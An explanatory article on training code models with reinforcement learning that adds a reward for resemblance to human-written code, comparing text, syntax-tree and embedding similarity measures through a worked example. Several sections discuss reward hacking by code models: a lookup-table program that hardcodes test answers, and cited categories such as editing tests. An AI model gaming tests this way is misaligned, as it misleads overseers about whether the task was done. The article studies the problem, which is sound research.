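# Reinforcement learning that rewards generated code for resembling human-written code

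## How code models learn from tests, and what tests leave out

Rewarding generated code for resembling human-written code is a variation on the reinforcement learning that developers now use to train language models as programmers. In the ordinary version the model writes programs, a computer runs them against tests, and the training procedure makes programs like the successful ones more likely. The variation adds a similarity reward, which rises as the code gets closer to something a person wrote. A commercial product has already had an aim of this kind. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning to train codex-1, the model that powered its Codex coding agent at launch, to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences" and to keep running tests until they pass. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before they merge it.)

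Reinforcement learning usually comes late in a model's training. Before it, developers often use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations (example solutions, usually written by people). Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to each demonstrated solution, token by token (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). This is a natural way to teach human style, but it doesn't check whether the programs the model later writes work. Training on tests does check this, but as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right in the Right Way*, it specifies what success means and leaves open how the model gets there.

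### One task, four programs

One example task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list that always holds at least two distinct values. The reference solution, written by an expert, is one line long. Below it are four programs that a model might produce.

```python
# Reference solution
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]

# A
def second_largest(values):
    return sorted(set(values))[-2]

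# B
def second_largest(xs):
    best = second = float("-inf")
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best, second = x, best
        elif second < x < best:
            second = x
    return second

# C
def second_largest(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (10, 40, 20, 30): 30, (-5, -1): -5}
    return answers[tuple(xs)]

# D
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

In the reference, `set` drops repeated values, `sorted` puts the rest in ascending order, and `[-2]` picks the second-to-last value. Program A is the same code with a variable renamed. B goes through the list once, tracking the two largest values. C looks up the tested inputs in a table and has no method for finding the answer. D doesn't remove duplicates.

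Suppose the test set consists of the three lists in C's table, none of which contains a repeated value. All four programs pass.

| Program | Three tests without duplicates | On [5, 5, 3], where the answer is 3 | A good reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, renamed variable | passes | returns 3 | accepts |
| B, single-pass loop | passes | returns 3 | accepts |
| C, lookup table | passes | crashes | rejects |
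| D, no `set` | passes | returns 5 | rejects |

### From test results to a changed model

Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs for a given prompt, here the task description. The policy draws its output at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield A on one draw and C on another. A test harness runs each program and returns the test reward, which may be 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise, or the fraction of tests passed. *DHRCL* (Wang, Li and Cheng, 2026) uses the fraction because it separates partly correct programs from those that fail completely.

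The reward then has to become a change in the model. Much recent work does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the tasks were mathematics questions and a learned model gave the scores. For code, developers can put the test reward in that model's place. GRPO samples a group of G outputs for one prompt and compares each output's reward with the others. Output number i, with reward r<sub>i</sub>, gets the advantage

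$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation within the group. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of outputs with a negative one, and a clipping rule limits how much any single update can gain from changing a probability. The procedure then moves on to fresh samples. In *DeepSeekMath* each group held 64 outputs.

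The four programs' advantages depend heavily on the tests. With the three weak tests, A to D all earn 1, so every difference from the mean is 0 and so is the standard deviation. Some versions of the formula, such as the one in *ReMaRL* (2026), add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are then 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that any group with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong. The policy therefore also learns nothing when every program fails. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a code model called DiffuCoder with ten samples per prompt, and its test reward stayed near zero throughout.

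If a fifth program is added and it crashes, the model does learn something from the group. The rewards are now 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The crashing program gets −2 and each of the other four gets +0.5, so training reinforces the lookup table as much as each of the two correct programs.

Better tests help separate correct programs from incorrect ones. With [5, 5, 3] as a fourth test and only A to D in the group, the pass/fail rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Scoring by the fraction of tests passed gives the same advantages. C and D would earn 0.75 instead of 0, but dividing by the standard deviation brings their advantages back to −1. However, if the policy can read the tests or learns their answers over repeated attempts, it can add another entry to the table in C and pass all four tests. Tests of returned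 values also can't separate A from B, since both are correct.

In its basic form, GRPO also gives every token of a program the same advantage. When a program passes, its clumsy names and needless branches therefore become more likely, along with the logic that made it pass.

Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began. Developers often restrain it with a KL penalty, a cost for assigning probabilities to outputs that differ from those of a fixed earlier model. For a prompt x and outputs y it is

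$$\beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). If the policy writes a program ten times as often as the earlier model did, that program's term in the average is log 10, or about 2.3. GRPO subtracts the penalty directly from the objective and leaves the rewards unchanged.

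The KL penalty is a form of regularisation, a term added to a training objective to keep the policy close to something preferred while it is trained on the main reward. The reference for the KL penalty is an earlier model, which may or may not write like a person. A similarity reward can also act as regularisation, with human code as the reference. The two overlap somewhat when the earlier model itself learned from human solutions, though Damani and colleagues report that in this case the KL penalty is generally less effective than a similarity reward at keeping outputs structurally close to human ones.

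### Passing the tests without doing the task

Program C is an example of reward hacking, which means obtaining a high reward in a way that does not accomplish the intended task. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) sorts the hacks open to coding agents into 54 categories. These include targeting specific test cases and hardcoding values, as well as cruder methods that other researchers have observed in practice, such as editing the tests. Program D technically fits the definition too, since it earns full reward on the weak tests without doing the task, but most programmers would just call it a bug. Training on the weak tests does not distinguish C from D, because both earn the same reward.

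*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It separates the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward used in training. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. The definition therefore mostly shows that any useful test reward is hackable in principle, and it does little to distinguish a decent test set from a bad one.

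*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more practical definition, based on a base policy, which is the behaviour the designer had in mind or started from. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on what the base policy does. Hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Suppose the base policy is an earlier model that almost never writes lookup tables. Among its programs, passing the tests correlates with being correct, so the tests are a reasonable proxy. During reinforcement learning, the model may then learn to write lookup tables constantly, and passing the tests would no longer correlate with being correct.

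This definition also gives a theoretical justification for regularisation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimising the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward. They prefer a penalty based on chi-squared divergence rather than KL, which compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there.

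Human programmers could plausibly serve as the theorem's base policy, since one of the paper's own examples, a traffic simulation, takes a standard model of human driving as its base. But the theorem doesn't directly support similarity rewards, because it concerns the distance between two whole patterns of behaviour, and closeness to one expert's program for one task is much narrower. The tests would also have to correlate with correctness among the programs that people write, and human programs like D weaken that correlation when the test set has no duplicates.

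### Correct code that is hard to change

Even a perfect test set would not measure maintainability, which is how easily later developers or models can understand, correct and extend code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) stress that two correct programs can differ in maintainability. In their experiments, coding agents were generally less successful when building on agent-written code than on human-written code.

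Programs A and B show how this can happen and why it is hard to score, since which one is more maintainable depends on what has to change. If a later developer wants the fifth-largest distinct value, A needs one changed number and B needs a rewrite. If the values start arriving one at a time from a source too large to hold in memory, B needs only a small change and A is the wrong design.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives some sense of how much tests miss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Roughly half of the patches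 that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after an adjustment for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. They also had no chance to revise after feedback, as a human contributor would, and METR does not claim a fundamental limit on what such agents can do. Maintainers can reject a patch for many reasons, so the figure does not directly measure maintainability.

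### Four meanings of "human-written style"

Human code is an obvious place to look for what tests leave out. But "write it the way a person would" could describe at least four different targets, and the four programs fare differently under each.

The narrowest target is one expert's solution to this task. Alongside the test reward, Wang and colleagues compare the generated program's abstract syntax tree (the tree of statements and expressions a parser builds from source code) with that of a verified reference solution. A does very well under such a target, while B does badly because its loop shares little structure with the expert's one line, even though a reviewer would accept B. Wang and colleagues warn against treating syntax-tree similarity as a measure of maintainability or of equivalent behaviour.

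Damani and colleagues try to match the range of solutions that people write. They train a discriminator, a model that learns to tell human demonstrations from the policy's own outputs, and reward the policy for programs that pass the tests and that the discriminator classifies as human-written. B should lose little reward, because many programmers would write its loop. The discriminator should recognize C as machine-written but probably not D, because people also forget about duplicates.

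Each codebase also has its own conventions. If a project requires type annotations, or already has a helper function for removing duplicates, its maintainers would send back A as well as B for changes. Some teams write these rules down for their agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Codex autonomous AI agents for software development* describes AGENTS.md files, in which a project can set out its testing conventions and code structure. A reference solution by an expert from outside the project may break all of these rules.

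A reward can also be based on a list of good practices, which requires no human solution for comparison. Ouyang and colleagues tested a reward of this type, using the score from Pylint, a program that inspects Python code without running it and reports errors, departures from convention and places that need restructuring. Their main goal was more correct programs, and style was secondary. Such a checker can flag an unused variable or a tangled function, but it finds little wrong with C, which is short and tidy, or with D.

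The claims that similarity rewards make code more maintainable and deter reward hacking both need testing against evidence. Damani and colleagues argue for something close to both, using small, human-like bug fixes as a proxy for maintainability. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) are more reserved in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers. For generating programs and fixing issues in existing projects, they advise basing the reward on test execution wherever tests can run and using similarity only as an auxiliary signal.

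The maintainability claim can hold only if code that is closer to the chosen target is also easier to change later, and B shows that a program can be far from the reference and still be good code. The claim about hacking depends on whether hacks look unlike human code. The lookup table does, but D differs from the expert's line by a single call to `set`, so a measure that rates A highly for its closeness to the reference will probably rate D highly too.

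## Measuring similarity by text and program structure

D's score depends on the measure. The simplest measures treat code as text and count what two programs have in common, while others parse both programs and compare their structure. All need a reference solution, which in the running example is the expert's line `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`.

### Matching text

Python comes with a text measure in difflib, a standard module for comparing sequences. Its similarity ratio is

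$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where T is the total number of elements in the two sequences and M is the number of matches. Identical sequences get 1, and sequences with nothing in common get 0. According to the Python documentation's *difflib* page, the module looks for the longest unbroken run that appears in both sequences, then searches again to the left and right of that run.

The elements can be characters, tokens or whole lines. Without the `def` line, the reference has 12 tokens (`return`, `sorted`, `(`, `set`, `(`, `xs`, `)`, `)`, `[`, `-`, `2` and `]`) and D has 9. The longest shared run is the five tokens `) [ - 2 ]`. Both programs also have `return sorted (` to the left of that run and `xs` between the two runs. That makes 9 matches, so D scores 18/21, or 0.86. The documentation's rule of thumb is that a score over 0.6 is a close match. Program A, which is correct, scores only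 slightly higher, with 11 matches and 22/24, or 0.92.

B has 37 tokens. The only ones it shares with the reference are `return`, `xs` and the round brackets, and never two in a row. With the reference as the first sequence, difflib matches `return`, which is almost at the end of B, and then has nothing left to match. The score is 2/49, or 0.04. With B first, it matches the two brackets around `"-inf"` instead, and the score doubles to 0.08. The order of the arguments can matter, as in the documentation's example of "tide" and "diet", which score 0.25 one way round and 0.5 the other. In either order, B, a correct program that a reviewer would accept, scores less than a tenth as much as the buggy D. Even the lookup table in C scores higher than B, at 10/56, or 0.18, because its last line contains `return`, `(xs)` and a closing square bracket.

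Normalised edit distance starts from the differences instead. The edit distance d, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{d(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

Turning the reference into D takes three deletions (`set` and one pair of brackets), so D scores 1 − 3/12, or 0.75. B is 35 edits away and scores 0.05.

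Both measures are sensitive to order. Suppose a file contains two functions of 20 lines each, with no lines in common, and the model writes the same two functions in the opposite order, which doesn't change the program's behavior. When the two versions are compared line by line, difflib can match only one of the functions and gives 0.5, while the edit similarity is 0.

Both measures give every element the same weight, so they don't reflect how a difference affects the program. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023), training raised the share of code completions that compile from 52% to 98%, but raised edit similarity to the original code only from 68.5 to 69.2 out of 100. Broken and working completions can evidently be about equally close to the original.

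### Characters, lines, files and patches

The choice of unit can change the result as much as the choice of formula. Compared line by line, A and D both score 0, because the body of the reference is a single line and neither program reproduces it exactly. Compared character by character with difflib, A scores 0.893 and D scores 0.894. D, which has a bug, scores very slightly higher than A, which has only a harmless change of name, because `values` is longer than `xs`.

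The score also depends on how much surrounding code is compared. Including the shared line `def second_largest(xs):` raises B's score from 0.04 to 0.23, even though B works the same way.

In a large file, this effect can outweigh everything else in the score. Suppose a file has 200 lines, the expert's fix replaces two adjacent lines, and the reward compares whole files line by line. A model that submits the file unchanged matches 198 lines and scores 396/400, or 0.99. Suppose another output fixes the bug correctly but replaces the same two lines with five that don't match the expert's. It scores lower, at 396/403, or 0.98. Although the gap is only 0.01, GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the gap would still produce full-sized advantages if similarity were the only reward and all the outputs scored about 0.98 or 0.99.

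Comparing patches instead of files removes most of this. A patch lists only the changes, usually with a few unchanged lines around them for context. The untouched file gives an empty patch, which has nothing in common with the expert's and scores 0.

Some credit for unchanged text remains, because difflib's patch format by default includes three lines of context on each side of a change. The expert's patch then has ten lines, apart from headers: six of context, two removed and two added. A wrong patch that removes the same two lines and adds two useless ones matches eight of the ten and scores 0.8. Without the context lines, it would score 0.5. This credit is partly deserved, because the model did find the right place to edit. But a patch that correctly fixes the bug somewhere else, such as in a helper function, can score close to 0.

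When a sequence has at least 200 elements, difflib by default treats any element whose repeats make up more than 1% of the sequence as junk and doesn't start matches from it. In a 200-line file, this mainly affects blank lines and lines with a single bracket, which still count when they are next to an ordinary match. In a patch compared character by character, it affects most of the common letters, so difflib can miss matches that are obvious to a reader. It is probably better to turn this setting off when using the ratio as a reward.

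### Comparing syntax trees

Many of the differences that text measures detect come from changes of name and layout. Comparing syntax trees can avoid these differences, and Wang and colleagues go further by normalising the trees first. They parse the code with Python 3.11's built-in parser and discard comments, docstrings (the descriptions that programmers put at the top of functions) and formatting. They then rename the programmer's own identifiers in order of first appearance, so `xs` in the reference and `values` in A might both become `v1`. They keep library names, operators, the types of control-flow statement and the constants −1, 0 and 1, but replace other numbers and strings with placeholders that record only their type.

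After these steps A and the reference have the same tree. Simplified, the trees of the reference and D look like this:

```
Reference                  D

body                       body
└─ return                  └─ return
   └─ index                   └─ index
      ├─ call                    ├─ call
      │  ├─ sorted               │  ├─ sorted
      │  └─ call                 │  └─ v1
      │     ├─ set               └─ minus
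      │     └─ v1                   └─ INT
      └─ minus
         └─ INT
```

Tree edit distance (TED) is the smallest number of single-node changes that turns one tree into the other. The standard changes are inserting a node, deleting a node (its children then move up to its parent) and changing a node's label. Wang and colleagues give every change a cost of 1 and define the similarity of trees A and B as

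$$\text{Sim}(A, B) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{TED}(A, B)}{|A| + |B|}\right)$$

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of nodes. A program that doesn't parse gets 0.

The reference's simplified tree has 10 nodes and D's has 8. Deleting the inner call and the name `set` turns the reference into D, so the similarity is 1 − 2/18, or 0.89. B's tree has 31 nodes, and turning the reference into B takes 21 insertions and 9 label changes, so the similarity is 1 − 30/41, or 0.27. A real parser produces more nodes, so the exact figures would differ somewhat.

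B's score is higher here than the 0.04 it got on tokens, mostly because of the formula. Two trees of the same shape with no labels in common still score 0.5, because changing every label gives an edit distance of only half of |A| + |B|. The useful part of the scale is therefore narrower than it appears. Qwen3-8B, one of the language models that Wang and colleagues trained, already averaged 0.55 on its accepted programs before that training.

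Length also limits both scores. A tree of 31 nodes can score at most 0.49 against a tree of 10, because matching their sizes takes at least 21 insertions. Even if B contained all 12 of the reference's tokens in order, its difflib ratio would be only 24/49, which is also 0.49. When the expert's solution is very short, both measures largely measure length.

### What normalisation removes

Normalisation can hide bugs. The line `sorted(set(xs))[-3]` returns the third-largest value instead of the second-largest, but it still scores 1. Its 3 and the reference's 2 both become the same integer placeholder, so the trees are identical. Keeping the constants −1, 0 and 1 doesn't catch this error, but it does catch some others. For example, `[-1]`, which returns the largest value, would score slightly below 1.

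Renaming variables by order of appearance can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose B were the reference and a model wrote the same loop with a harmless extra line, `n = len(xs)`, at the top. The new variable takes the number that belonged to `best`, and `best`, `second` and `x` all move up by one. Those three variables occur 15 times, and each occurrence now has a different label from its counterpart in the reference. The extra line can lower the similarity score by much more than the five or so nodes it adds would on their own.

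The larger issue for this use of similarity is that normalisation discards much of what reviewers mean by style. A version of the reference with a meaningless parameter name, no docstring and an unhelpful comment scores 1, and so does a carefully named and documented version. Unexplained numbers in the middle of a calculation, a common complaint in code review, don't lower the score either. Only the arrangement of statements and expressions and the choice of library functions remain. These are part of style too, and perhaps harder to fix later, but they aren't what most people have in mind when they ask for readable code.

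Text measures take names and comments into account, but only as agreement with the expert's code. A renames `xs` to `values`, which many reviewers would consider an improvement, and scores 0.92 on tokens. It would score the same if it renamed `xs` to `q`. Adding comments lowers the score when the reference has none, however useful the comments are. A text measure can therefore reward good names only where the expert chose good names and the model chose the same ones, and a structural measure cannot reward them at all.

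### Matching sub-trees and data flow

PPOCoder, the method that Shojaee and colleagues propose, uses two other structural measures. One counts how many sub-trees of the reference also appear in the generated program:

$$R_{\text{ast}} = \frac{\text{number of matched sub-trees}}{\text{number of sub-trees in the reference}}$$

The procedure goes through the sub-trees of the reference one at a time and looks for each in the generated program.

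This gives very different results from tree edit distance. In the normalised trees above, each node and everything beneath it count as one sub-tree. The reference has 10 sub-trees, and D contains 4 of them: `sorted`, `v1`, the placeholder, and the minus sign with its placeholder. The missing call to `set` is deep in the tree, so its absence changes every sub-tree that would contain it, up to the body. D scores 0.40, compared with 0.89 under tree edit distance. That is arguably a better score for a buggy program, but any other change at the same depth, including a correct one, would lower the score about as much.

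The denominator includes only the reference's sub-trees, so extra code doesn't lower the score. Suppose someone pastes the expert's line into C, below the existing `return` statement, where it can never run. The program is still a lookup table, but it now contains 9 of the 10 sub-trees and scores 0.90. Tree edit distance would give it 0.43 because it penalizes the extra nodes. A policy that never sees the reference can't copy from it, but a longer program still has more chances to contain a matching piece, and this measure doesn't penalize length.

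The other measure compares data flow, meaning where each variable gets its value. The method builds a graph for each program, with variables as nodes and an edge from one variable to another when the second takes its value from the first. The score is again a share of the reference:

$$R_{\text{dfg}} = \frac{\text{number of matched edges}}{\text{number of edges in the reference}}$$

Comparing data flow can expose a bug that barely changes the text. Suppose B is the reference, and a model writes `best, second = x, x` where B has `best, second = x, best`. One token out of 37 differs, so the difflib ratio is 0.97. But `second` now takes its value from `x` instead of the old `best`, so one of the reference's flows is missing. Data flow doesn't expose every such bug, since changing `x > best` to `x < best` also breaks the program but leaves all the flows unchanged.

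Shojaee and colleagues call this a semantic matching score and expect it to improve logical correctness. But the reference function is so short that it has only one flow to match, from the parameter to the one place that uses it. All four candidates contain an equivalent flow, so all four get full marks.

The table compares the four programs on every measure so far, using tokens for the text measures and the simplified, normalised trees for the structural ones.

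| Program | difflib ratio | Edit similarity | Tree edit similarity | Sub-trees matched | Data flow matched | A good reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, renamed variable | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | accepts |
| B, single-pass loop | 0.04 or 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 1.00 | accepts |
| C, lookup table | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.00 | rejects |
| D, no `set` | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 1.00 | rejects |

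Every measure except data flow ranks the programs in the order A, D, C, B. This puts B, the correct loop, below a program that cheats. B scores especially badly because the reference is only one line long, and the gap would often be smaller with longer solutions. But whatever the example, these measures cannot detect when two differently written programs do the same thing. This is one reason some researchers instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent each program.

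More references could raise B's score. When a problem has several verified solutions, Wang and colleagues use the highest similarity to any of them, so B would score 1 if the references included a loop like its own. This is possible with datasets such as APPS, which Shojaee and colleagues used and which has 10,000 programming problems with an average of 23 Python solutions each. However, extra references can only raise scores, so they would not lower D's.

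### CodeBLEU, and how well it tracks correctness

CodeBLEU combines several of these ideas in one number. It's a weighted sum of four scores:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha N + \beta W + \gamma S + \delta F$$

N is the overlap in n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. W is the same overlap with extra weight on the programming language's keywords. S is the sub-tree match and F is the data-flow match, both of which PPOCoder computes using CodeBLEU's procedure. The four weights add up to 1 and determine how much the result depends on text or on structure.

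The n-gram part has the same weakness as the other text measures. All eight of D's pairs of adjacent tokens also occur in the reference, while none of B's do. Longer runs do show the difference between D and the reference, since only two of D's six runs of four tokens occur there.

CodeBLEU can give a high score to a program that hasn't been changed at all. Shojaee and colleagues tested models on translating programs from one language to another, and included a "naive copy" baseline that submits the original program as its own translation. From C++ to C, the copy scored 63.9 out of 100, although under 5% of the copies compiled as C. CodeT5, a model fine-tuned for the task, scored 66.0, and 71% of its translations compiled. Some overlap is inevitable because C and C++ are closely related. From C++ to Python, the copy scored only 17.8. Any CodeBLEU score for a translation or an edit is therefore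 hard to interpret without the score of the unchanged input.

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tests similarity scores directly against correctness. Its benchmark has 115 problems that ask for concurrent Java programs, in which several threads run at once. A program passes if it compiles and Java PathFinder, which systematically explores the orders in which the threads can run, reports no errors. These labels seem fairly reliable, since the researchers checked 115 passing programs by hand and confirmed 106. They ran 23 models on the benchmark and also scored each program's similarity to a reference solution, focusing on the syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU.

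Some of the weakest models had respectable similarity scores.

| Model | Problems solved at the first attempt, out of 115 | Average CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 89 | 0.576 |
| claude-opus-4-1 | 78 | 0.579 |
| llama3.3:70b | 57 | 0.514 |
| wizardcoder:33b | 48 | 0.458 |
| zephyr:7b | 4 | 0.531 |
| mistral:7b | 3 | 0.503 |

Zephyr solved 4 problems and mistral solved 3, yet both scored higher on average than wizardcoder, which solved 48. Nearly all of zephyr's failures were compilation errors. A missing import or a misplaced bracket can stop a program from compiling while leaving most of its text and structure intact. Wang and colleagues give unparsable code a 0, which would penalize the misplaced bracket but not the missing import.

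The correlation between the 23 models' average CodeBLEU scores and their average pass rates works out at about 0.72, and the same three models score highest on both. Huang and colleagues conclude that CodeBLEU is only weakly correlated with correctness, which understates the relationship between these averages. CodeBLEU might give a rough idea of which of two models is stronger, but zephyr's results are a reason not to rely on it.

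A reward has to rank individual programs, which is harder, and CodeBLEU does much worse at it. Correct programs had a higher median score (0.536) than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlapped substantially, so some incorrect programs scored higher than correct ones. The average for passing programs also barely differed from the average for all programs. Zephyr's programs almost never worked, yet their average score was 0.531, very close to the median for correct programs.

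Concurrent code is probably a hard case for any measure of this kind. Leaving out one `synchronized` keyword, which stops two threads from running the same code at the same time, can make a long and otherwise correct program wrong. CodeBLEU may do better on ordinary sequential code, where more mistakes change the program's overall structure, although D is sequential and its mistake is just one missing call.

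## Measuring similarity with embeddings and model judges

An embedding turns a program into a vector, a list of numbers, so that a computer can compare two programs without lining up their text. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

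### Vectors made by counting

The simplest way to turn code into a vector is to count features such as function calls, index operations, loops and `if` tests (including `elif`). With these four counts, the reference has two calls and one index operation, so its vector is (2, 1, 0, 0). D has one fewer call, so its vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). The cosine similarity between D and the reference is (2×1 + 1×1) / (√5 × √2), or 0.95. B's vector is (1, 0, 1, 2), and it scores 0.37. The lookup table in C has one call and one index operation, so it gets the same vector as D.

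Ouyang and colleagues tested a similarity reward that works this way with many more counts. One vector counts runs of one to three tokens, with less weight on runs that are common everywhere. The other counts each type of syntax-tree node and each parent-child pair of types, and also records the tree's depth. The reward is 0.3 times the cosine of the token vectors plus 0.7 times the cosine of the tree vectors.

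Measures based on counts are much less sensitive to order than text measures. If a model writes two functions in the opposite order from the expert, nearly all the counts stay the same. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall length of a vector, so repetition in the code lowers the score only slightly.

Counting doesn't help much with the running example, though. On plain counts of single tokens, A scores 0.94, D 0.92, C 0.52 and B 0.14, the same order as before. A harmless change and a serious bug can get identical scores. Replacing `xs` with `values` gives 15/16, and so does replacing `sorted` with `list`, which returns the values in no reliable order. The tree vectors can't distinguish these two changes either, because they record that a name occurs but not which name, so both programs score 1 on the part that makes up 70% of the reward.

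### Vectors learned from code

A vector of token counts treats `sorted` and `list` as no more alike than `sorted` and `return`. A learned embedding can represent the first pair as more alike, because it comes from a model trained on a large amount of code. Many of these models learn by predicting hidden tokens from the code around them, which tends to give similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts.

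Some embedding models produce one vector for a whole file or program, and others produce one per token. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of the same name that uses per-token vectors to evaluate generated code. The embedding model processes the task description followed by the program and outputs a vector for each token. The measure drops the vectors for the description and for punctuation, then computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of every remaining token in the generated program and every remaining token in the reference.

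Precision P is the average, over the generated tokens, of each token's best match in the reference. Recall R is the average, over the reference tokens, of each token's best match in the generated program. For predicting correctness, Zhou and colleagues combine them in a way that favours recall:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9\,P + R}$$

D shows why this kind of score may miss a small bug. Without punctuation, the reference has six tokens (`return`, `sorted`, `set`, `xs`, `-` and `2`), and D has all of them except `set`. Suppose identical tokens have a similarity of 1 and the best match for `set` has a similarity of 0.8. Precision is then 1, recall is 5.8/6, and F<sub>3</sub> is 0.97. In practice, identical tokens score a little below 1 because each vector also depends on the surrounding code, and the full method can give rare tokens more weight, but five of the six tokens still match almost perfectly.

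The assumed score of 0.8 is modest, since Zhou and colleagues found that random pairs of unrelated programs averaged 0.78 in Java and 0.76 in C++. B would therefore almost certainly score far above the 0.04 it got from text matching, but so would a program for some other task. It matters more whether B scores above C and D. B seems unlikely to score above D, because it would have to match the reference better than a program made almost entirely of the reference's own tokens.

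Zhou and colleagues suggest rescaling the scores so that unrelated code gets about 0. This makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't change their ranking. It also doesn't change GRPO's advantages if similarity is the only reward.

### Renaming, small bugs and overall accuracy

The published examples are more encouraging than D. In one, the reference searches a list and returns the position of an item. A wrong candidate keeps the same loop but only returns whether the item is there, while a correct candidate finds the position with a different kind of loop. BLEU, a standard measure of n-gram overlap, scores the wrong candidate higher, and CodeBERTScore scores the correct one higher. In another, the task is to count a string's occurrences, including overlapping ones. The wrong candidate misses the overlaps because it moves ahead by the length of the string after each match instead of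 by one character. CodeBERTScore again scores the correct candidate higher.

The second case is fairly close to a one-token bug, but Zhou and colleagues picked it to illustrate cases where their measure succeeds and the best competing measure fails, so the example doesn't show how often that happens.

There is even less evidence on renaming. Zhou and colleagues argue that CodeBERTScore can match variables by their role even when the names differ, but the programs in the list example all use the same names. Their one small test with a renamed variable uses `shutil.rmtree(folder)` as the reference. CodeBERTScore ranks `os.rmdir(folder)` first, `os.rmdir(f)` second and `(folder)` last, while a measure based on runs of characters ranks `(folder)` above `os.rmdir(f)`. In this test, renaming the variable lowers the CodeBERTScore, but less than leaving out the function call does.

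However, the two functions in that test aren't interchangeable. `shutil.rmtree` deletes a folder and everything in it, while `os.rmdir` works only on an empty folder. Swapping one for the other would cause a bug in many programs, and a measure that treats related functions as near-equivalents will tend to penalize it too little. This is hard to avoid because the models learn from context. `min` and `max` occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are likely to be similar even though exchanging them usually breaks the program.

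Larger evaluations show a modest improvement over older measures. Zhou and colleagues scored programs that OpenAI's Codex model had written for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests. They measured how well the scores agreed with the test results using Kendall's tau, which compares pairs of programs for the same problem. In their definition, a tau of 0 means the measure ranks half the pairs correctly, and a tau of 1 means it ranks all of them correctly.

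| Measure | Tau, Java | Tau, C++ | Tau, Python | Tau, JavaScript | Pairs ranked correctly, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.496 | 0.175 | 0.366 | 0.261 | 68% |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 | 71% |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the tau values. GRPO relies on these comparisons between programs for the same problem. In Python, CodeBERTScore misorders roughly three pairs out of ten. METEOR, a word-matching measure designed for machine translation, does about as well. The Python scores varied by about 0.09 between runs, which is more than the gap between CodeBERTScore and CodeBLEU.

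CodeBERTScore has a clearer lead in predicting human grades. Experienced developers graded short Python snippets from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem accurately), and tau with their grades was 0.517 for CodeBERTScore and 0.350 for CodeBLEU. But the developers were grading usefulness, so this isn't evidence that CodeBERTScore measures good style.

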